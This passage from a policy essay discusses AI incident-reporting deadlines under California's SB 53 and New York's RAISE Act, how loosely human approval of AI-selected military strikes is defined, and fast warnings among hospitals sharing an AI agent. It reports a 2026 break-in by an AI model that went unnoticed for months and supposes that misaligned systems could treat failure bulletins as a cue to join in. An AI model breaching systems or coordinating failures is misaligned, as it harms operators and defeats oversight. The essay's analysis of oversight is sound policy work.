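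The word "involved" is broad enough to cover an officer who approves every AI-selected target without time to question any. Pressure to act faster during a war could therefore make the agreement meaningless without anyone breaking it. A rule setting the minimum time or information an officer must have before approving a strike would be harder to erode, but also harder for a rival to verify.

American legislators have also begun to rehearse. *Red Kraken* describes a tabletop exercise on cyber defence that CSIS, a Washington think tank, led on 21 July 2026 with members of two House of Representatives committees.

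### Reports in days, failures in hours

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control, as Stix and colleagues mention. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

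These deadlines would not have helped stop the failures of recent years. Engineers withdrew CrowdStrike's faulty file and ended Amazon's 2025 outage within a day, and the stock market crash of 2010 lasted only minutes. A report within 72 hours could still have helped CrowdStrike's customers, who needed days to make repairs.

Reports within days are more useful before a crisis, when they could supply the early warning that Christiano feared people would never get. A public authority that collects reports of small failures from every company could notice that several companies' models fail in the same way, which no company can see from its own records. But the reporting deadline starts to run only when a developer notices a failure. Anthropic did not discover a January 2026 break-in by one of its models until August, so a deadline of any length would have started about seven months late. The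 duty to report also falls on the models' developers, although the staff of a hospital or a port may be the first to see a failure.

During a crisis, people would need warnings within minutes. Suppose 40 hospitals use the same ordering agent and a fault reaches four of them every hour. A warning after one hour would protect the other 36, but after ten hours the fault would have reached them all. Hospitals could agree to warn each other directly, without waiting for a government to decide whether the event counts as critical. Some of these warnings would be false alarms, and each false alarm might lead all 40 hospitals to switch off agents that were working properly.

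Fast warnings also carry a risk that slow ones mostly avoid. Misaligned systems that read a bulletin reporting many AI failures might take it as a sign to join in. The hospitals should therefore send their warnings to people, over a line that their AI systems can't monitor.
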